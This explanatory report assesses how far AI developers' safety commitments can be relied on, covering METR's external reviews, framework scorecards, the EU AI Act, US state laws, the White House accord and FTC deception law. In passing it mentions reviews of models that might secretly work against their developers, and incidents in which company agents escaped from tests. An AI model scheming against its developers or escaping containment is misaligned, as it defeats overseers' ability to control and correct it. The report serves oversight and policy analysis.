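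The companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Before approving the release of its information, a company could also withdraw without anyone outside knowing. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company began the exercise and withdrew.

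METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report seems to have appeared by early December, and the large assessment METR published in November covered only Anthropic. An assessor should therefore treat the pilot as a snapshot of early 2026. A second round would be useful even if it found nothing new, because a company that had agreed to the first would have to explain why it refused the second.

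### Grading the documents

Few organisations can examine a company from the inside, but anyone can read its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions, and the four areas are weighted equally. A framework scores zero on a criterion it ignores, 50 per cent for a moderately good treatment with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one.

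The graders scored discretionary wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will", because an outsider can't use it to predict what the company will do or to show afterwards that the company broke its word. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague wording by letting a third party audit its practices, since the auditor can see what the company does.

Stelling and colleagues treat limits on risk relative to competitors as another way for companies to keep discretion, and warn that these limits could let the whole industry weaken its standards. Such limits are also hard to reconcile with the criterion for risk tolerance, which the graders define as the maximum risk a company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

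The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The graders expected low scores because they were judging a young industry by standards that other industries had developed over decades. They therefore also calculated a *peer ceiling*, which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The ceiling is 51 per cent in the third version of the paper, the source of all the figures here, so a company could nearly triple the median score by copying what its rivals had already written.

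The gap is widest in governance, where a company that adopted the best current practice would score 75 per cent, but the median score is 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Both arrangements are common in other industries and require no scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, even a company that adopted the best current practice would score only 28 per cent.

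The graders checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that a framework removes 34 per cent of the risk. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a model would cause harm before reaching it. The American wildlife agencies avoid this mistake by judging separately whether a measure will be carried out and whether it will work.

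The scores can't show whether a company has broken its promises either. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final framework, which it published a month after releasing the model. A grader who read only the final text would not know that they had existed.

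Two other details affect how far an assessor can rely on the rankings. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause that the company has since dropped.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that puts more weight on practice. The edition that Stelling and colleagues compare with their own work uses 33 indicators in six areas, and considers safety research and model cards, among other things, as well as frameworks. This difference changes the rankings. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20, because Meta committed more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind used more phrases such as "may be updated if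 deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead, as did AI Lab Watch, which also looks beyond the frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

An index that counts practice is more useful for judging how responsibly a company behaves today, while scores for commitments better show what it could drop tomorrow without breaking its word. A company that scores much higher on practice than on commitments is acting responsibly in ways it has not promised to continue.

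### When Anthropic has to admit a reviewer

Anthropic's policy says that the company will "work toward" regular outside review of its Risk Reports. The firm requirement is much narrower. Anthropic must get at least one full external review when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- it covers a *highly capable* model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research
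- the public version is *significantly redacted*, meaning that it leaves out so much important information that a reader could not judge whether to agree with it

Anthropic's report needs outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold and the public version has serious redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if it concludes that none has, even a heavily redacted report needs no outside review. The redactions count as serious if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks they are. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if they thought the public version was misleading.

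Since April 2026 the trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, which can be public or private. According to The Next Web and Mowshowitz, it had not requested one by the time of the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next report. METR reviewed the August report at Anthropic's invitation, not at the trust's request.

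For a full review under its policy, Anthropic must consult the board about the choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval. It must send the reviewer the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, removing only what it must for legal reasons. Reviewers judge the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

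The timetable is weak because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, and any deployment decision that depends on it, before the reviewer has finished. Anthropic hopes to move towards having reviews ready before the board and the trust consider the report, but it has not promised to. Under the present rules, a reviewer could conclude, a month after a model's release, that the model should have stayed private.

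The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This review covers only procedure, so it could show that a Risk Report came out on time, for example, but not that its conclusions were right.

### What METR found in November

METR examined two parts of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on models that might secretly work against their developers. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

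METR spent 11 weeks studying private data to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. In August the company had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

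The numbers show why the two could disagree. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An interval with two near its middle can't settle whether the rate has doubled. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.)

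Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". If Anthropic came to the same view, its next heavily redacted Risk Report would need a full external review. But the policy depends on what Anthropic concludes, so an outside reviewer such as METR can't trigger that requirement, though it can make it embarrassing for the company to deny that the threshold has been crossed.

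Outsiders also have little means of checking METR's opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have read it differently.

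Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. His argument has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

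METR's terms have varied a good deal from one engagement to the next:

| METR's work | Private evidence | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | Supplementary document, written answers, material from an earlier review | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and information about their use | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the final text | Some supporting details |
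| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Unreleased models' scores, other internal data, staff interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, but it removed a great deal from the November assessment, which used the most sensitive data. A lack of redactions may therefore only mean that the reviewer saw little worth hiding. The November assessment is harder to check than the others, but METR had much more information when it reached its conclusions.

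### Dependence on goodwill

Critics object that reviewers who rely on companies for access will be reluctant to offend them. METR admits that this affects its work. It wrote that its need for good relationships influenced the design of its four-company pilot, including the silent exit, and gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under METR's announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

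METR's record shows that its dependence on companies has not stopped it from criticizing them. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, even though Anthropic could have blocked the review, and in November it contradicted the company on an important threshold. Anthropic has kept working with METR, and in October began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But outsiders can judge only the reviews that companies allowed to be published, and those reviews omit the claims that METR decided were not worth a dispute with the company.

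How much this matters depends on what the company can do with a bad result. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a safeguard has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If every review is published in full, a favourable one cuts the chance of a flaw to about 8 per cent. That figure stays the same if the company can veto publication, because it would use the veto to block unfavourable reviews, and a favourable review would still mean that the reviewer looked and found nothing.

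Letting a company soften a review is worse than letting it veto publication. If the company can get the text changed to read like a favourable review in half the cases where the reviewer finds a flaw, a favourable review still leaves a 20 per cent chance of a flaw. An assessor reading a published review should therefore worry more about whether the reviewer could say what the company had changed than about whether the company held a veto. This makes METR's right to disclose redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them, very valuable.

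A company's veto over publication matters when no review appears. During the review that ended in May, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had been published. The silent exit in the four-company pilot removed that protection, because outsiders could not know that a review had begun. A company that wants credit for inviting reviewers could easily fix this by announcing each review at the start and agreeing to let the reviewer announce when it ends.

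Money is another source of dependence. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company. It also warns against reviewers whose income and standing "depend entirely" on work for AI developers such as itself. Because of the word "entirely", a firm that got most of its income from AI developers could still pass. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's later announcement about embedded evaluators, is stricter. It states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

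A shortage of qualified people makes these problems harder to fix. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If only a handful of groups can do the work, a company can't easily replace a critical reviewer with an equally credible one, which gives the reviewer some leverage. But if the company stops cooperating, the public has no substitute for that reviewer either, and a reviewer with more requests than its staff can handle may favour the companies that are easiest to work with.

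When disclosure is voluntary, political pressure can give a company some reason to publish an assessor's findings. After Anthropic's models were involved in three security incidents, members of Congress asked the company whether it would publish METR's findings on the incidents in full, and by what date. In the letter, released by Representative Casar's office, they also complained about Anthropic's "unwillingness" to give them information they had already requested. Such a letter makes a refusal more embarrassing, but it does not oblige the company to open its records, as a legally required audit would.

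## When does AI law let a commitment count against a risk?

Few AI laws let a regulator accept a developer's promise as a sufficient response to a risk. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission make a promise legally binding and then close the case. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. No US federal law contains either provision, though a developer that misleads customers about its safeguards may break consumer protection law.

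### How the EU can make a promise binding

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the current threshold at 10^25 calculations in training, which covered all the leading models at the time. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

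The European Commission's *Article 93*, a page with the official text, sets out how the Commission can accept a promise. Combined with the powers in the two articles before it, the procedure can run as follows:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission may request safeguards. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
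4. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
5. During the dialogue, the developer may offer commitments to reduce the risk.
6. The Commission may issue a decision that makes those commitments binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action".

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model's weapons filter misses a quarter of attacks. The developer offers to install a stronger filter within two months and to restrict access to the model until then. If the Commission accepts, both promises become legal duties that the developer can't escape by rewriting its safety framework, and the Commission takes no further action on that risk.

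The Commission can therefore rely on measures that the developer has not yet taken. Judge Stewart gave such measures no weight in the Oregon salmon case, but relying on them is safer here because the Commission's decision makes them legally binding, while Oregon's were voluntary. However, Article 93 sets no standard for how certain the Commission must be that the developer will carry out the measures or that they will work. The Commission can decide whether to ask for the kind of evidence that American wildlife agencies require, such as a budget and a schedule.

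### What happens if the developer breaks it

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure with one in EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. Microsoft made such a commitment in 2009, promising to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a web browser. An update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, but the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Anthropic's missing filters also resulted from a technical error, but no regulator had made Anthropic's commitment binding.

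Competition law explicitly makes breaching a binding commitment a ground for a fine, but the AI Act is less clear. *Article 101* of the Act lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to provide information, failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The European Commission could argue that a broken commitment falls under the first or third ground, but a developer could reply that it had offered the measure and the Commission had never requested it.

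*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. In an emergency, if the Commission has initial evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

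The same regulation gives the Commission's evaluators stronger rights than the voluntary agreements of autumn 2026 gave embedded evaluators. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous year. The Commission would therefore have to consider a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture when judging an expert's independence.

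### Commitments and the size of a fine

A fine under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. The most natural reading is that keeping a commitment lowers the fine somewhat and breaking one could raise it.

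A smaller fine would reward the company's conduct, but it would not be evidence that its models are any safer.

The maximum fine is large enough to deter some breaches. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $500 million by breaking its promise and had an even chance of being penalised, so the penalty had to exceed $1 billion to deter it. Three per cent of turnover exceeds that only if the company's turnover is above about $33 billion. For a smaller developer, the threat of losing access to the European market may matter more. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and its own inquiries restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, which helps when a failure stays hidden for a long time.

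### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable. As CSET explains, the developer compares its estimates with measurable risk tiers it has already defined. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, such as how far it could help a novice make a weapon, and the developer must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

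The developer must leave a *safety margin* when it makes this decision. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have missed some of its abilities
- safeguards may fail, for instance because users get round them or somebody switches them off

Suppose a developer decides that its weapons filter must stop at least 90 per cent of attacks, and the filter stops 92 per cent in tests. If the developer expects attackers to find new methods that lower this by five percentage points, the two-point margin is too small, and the developer must improve the filter or add another safeguard before going ahead. A promise to improve the filter later would not be enough, because the risk must be acceptable first.

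Like an assessor's discount on promises, the margin for safeguards allows for the chance that protection will be missing when it is needed. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who must justify it to the AI Office, so two companies with equally good filters could reach different decisions.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains no provision allowing a developer to accept a higher risk because a rival has weaker safeguards. Rivals can raise the standard, however, because appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer may do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already acceptable, but a careless rival's model would not qualify as a reference.

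A company could still try to take marginal risk into account when defining its risk tiers, because it writes them itself. It might define a dangerous model as one that gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere, much as Meta's framework does. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that a model below that tier poses an acceptable risk, which would be difficult if the model gave attackers a lot of help.

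A company can leave the code, but the Act would still require it to assess and reduce systemic risks and to find another way to show that it was doing so. An assessor can therefore expect some protection to remain if the company leaves, although the company might choose different safeguards.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked large developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor them after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests.

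Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said it did not know how many incidents there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and that it had learned of some from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A regulator that has to rely on such reports would also struggle to check a binding commitment.

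Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If these lawyers are right, the code's promise not to continue developing a model with unacceptable risks may be hard to enforce until the model is released.

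The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers. It had therefore not yet used Article 93 to accept a commitment from either company. Christoph also warns that the AI Office has few staff for this work, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

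### California's published frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

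The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards, decides whether they are adequate and uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds or require particular safeguards. If a framework requires a weapons filter, the developer must run it, but if the framework commits the developer only to "consider" one, the developer can comply by considering the filter and deciding against it.

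A developer can also change its framework at any time. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect. Anthropic's own policy, however, requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, and whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. That is far less than the $500 million gain in the earlier example, but a court finding that a large developer broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

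Vague wording makes a commitment hard to enforce even when the law requires the company to keep it. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods.

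Assessors also need to check which document the law covers. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable as part of the compliance framework, though a false statement about the promise could still break the law.

SB 53 allows a developer to make its safeguards depend on what competitors do. If its framework lets it weaken a filter after a competitor does, the developer can do so and still comply. The law does give outsiders a way to enforce the framework's conditions on such a change, such as a duty to announce it first.

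### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

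The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied whatever the company's framework permitted, so a developer could not have avoided it by lowering its own standards. Lawmakers removed the ban in the final amendments.

Illinois's SB 315 adds required audits to the state rules. An audit could reveal gaps like the one Anthropic missed in its contractor platforms. A company also could not postpone a required audit indefinitely by arguing over the terms, as it can with a voluntary evaluation. But auditing compliance with a framework would not show that the framework is strict enough.

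### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
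2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord describes what companies "should" do and creates no new regulatory requirements. But it ends with the signatories declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as reproduced in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. A company that ignored the accord's four layers would therefore find it hard to argue that it had only endorsed them as good practice.

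The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could hire an auditor and keep a damning report secret without breaching the accord, provided that its board dealt with the problems. When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

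The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly supports the accord. It argues that a flexible standard can keep up with the technology better than detailed rules, and that auditors may find faults before they cause harm. Audit records could also help a court decide whether a company was reckless or faced an unforeseeable problem. If the four layers became normal practice, courts might eventually expect them even of companies that never signed the accord.

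Cato also objects that a new developer could ignore the accord and that courts would take time to turn it into a general standard. Nobody has defined a "robust" control or decided whether a company that passes its audit is safe from legal action. Cato is especially worried that the accord places no limits on the government, which could use vague promises to justify punishing a company it disliked.

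Those who want stronger regulation have a different complaint, which is that the accord, as PYMNTS describes it, leaves the policing to the companies that build the models. That criticism is fair for the internal controls. The outside audit only partly answers it, because the company chooses the auditor and can keep the findings private. The accord does acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps". The companies behind the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) similarly expected regulation to replace their pledges, which they kept unevenly.

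Signing a commitment does not by itself count against a risk. If the audit stays private, an assessor would at least need to know what the auditor examined and whether it reached favourable conclusions.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, may be able to enforce some of these promises. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC must show that:

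- the company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers
- consumers who interpreted it reasonably would have been misled
- the point was *material*, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a consumer suffered harm. If a developer advertises that its weapons filter checks every request, but a faulty setting exempts some users, the claim could be deceptive even if the developer believed it.

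Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because a developer that promises to pause before releasing a dangerous model has not made a false statement merely by changing its mind later. The FTC would have a better case if it could show that the company never intended to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after deciding not to honour it. Wording such as "strongly consider" would weaken the case, because a customer could not reasonably treat it as a guarantee.

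The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers' choices. It generally presumes that explicit product claims and claims about safety are material, which would help in a case about a filter. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team is less obviously material. It may have influenced researchers deciding where to work, but few people would have chosen ChatGPT because of it.

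A company that withdraws a promise openly is usually in a stronger legal position than one that breaks it quietly, because people who use the product after the announcement can no longer rely on the old promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it published and explained the change, so the withdrawal itself would be hard to call deceptive. Someone could still argue that the earlier promise misled people about how firm the commitment was.

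Even an open withdrawal can break the law if it affects people who have already relied on the promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal information. The FTC objected that the company had shared it anyway, and that it had later changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information collected under the old ones. An AI developer that promised a business customer a safeguard for the length of a contract might face a similar complaint if it removed the safeguard early. A promise about a future model gives customers much less to rely on.

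Penalties for a first deception are also limited. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. However, the agency generally cannot impose them for a first deceptive statement alone. It more often obtains an order controlling the company's future conduct, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in a settlement announced in 2011, and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking the order. An FTC order can thus make a promise binding, as an Article 93 decision does in Europe, but only after the company has allegedly misled people.

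The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, even if the company has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This power could matter for developers that say little about their safety measures, since the deception rules on their own give companies a reason to promise less.

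### Where the FTC inquiry stands

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC subpoenaed both companies in October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported its confirmation.

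The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials may matter because the FTC needs to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency also reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, so courts may examine some of OpenAI's claims whatever the FTC decides.

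The inquiry began before the companies signed the accord, and it has not established that the FTC can enforce the accord's promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. The possibility of FTC enforcement makes false claims riskier for companies, but an assessor should not count it as a safeguard that already lowers the risk from their models.

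### Enforceable is not the same as irrevocable

A law can make a promise enforceable without making it hard to withdraw. SB 53, for example, requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company change the text. A promise can also be hard to withdraw but unenforceable. If a company wrote a promise into its charter that only an outside trust could amend, but nobody had the right to sue, the company could still ignore the promise.

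In the worked example, the company had a 25 per cent chance of keeping its filter promise in a race. This combined a 50 per cent chance that the promise was still in force with a 50 per cent chance that the company would carry it out if it was. Suppose a law raises the chance of carrying it out to 90 per cent, and an outside veto over amendments ensures that the promise stays in force:

| Promise | In force during a race | Carried out if in force | Filter runs in a race | Residual risk |
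|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither enforceable nor irrevocable | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Enforceable only | 50% | 90% | 45% | 2.2% |
| Irrevocable only | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 90% | 1.2% |

Only the promise that is both enforceable and irrevocable meets a limit of 2 per cent. The figures are invented, and a real law might also affect how often companies withdraw promises, because they must explain the change in public. But an assessor would make a serious mistake by giving a framework that has become legally enforceable as much credit as one the company can no longer amend.

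Even a commitment backed by law can be revoked, because governments can change the law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override those laws. Still, a developer can amend its own framework the day a rival releases a better model, but it cannot repeal SB 53.

The main arrangements compare as follows in early December 2026:

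| Promise | Is it enforceable? | Can the company change it? | Who checks? | What is the penalty? | Does rivals' conduct matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment made binding under Article 93 | Yes | Not by its own decision | The Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | Reopened proceedings, and possibly a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the commitment makes it relevant |
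| EU Code of Practice | Not directly, but the AI Act's duties are | It can leave the code but not the Act | The AI Office and outside evaluators | A fine under Article 101 for breaching the Act | Better practice can raise the standard; weaker practice is no excuse |
| Framework under state law | Yes, while it stands | Yes; in California it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York from 2027 | Yes, if the framework has a competitor clause |
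| White House Accord | Not by its own terms | Nothing in the text prevents it | An auditor the company chooses, and its board | None | The text has no competitor clause |
| Public promise covered by the FTC Act | Only if the company misleads consumers | Usually, if it does so openly and only for the future | The FTC | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it | Only if the promise depends on rivals |
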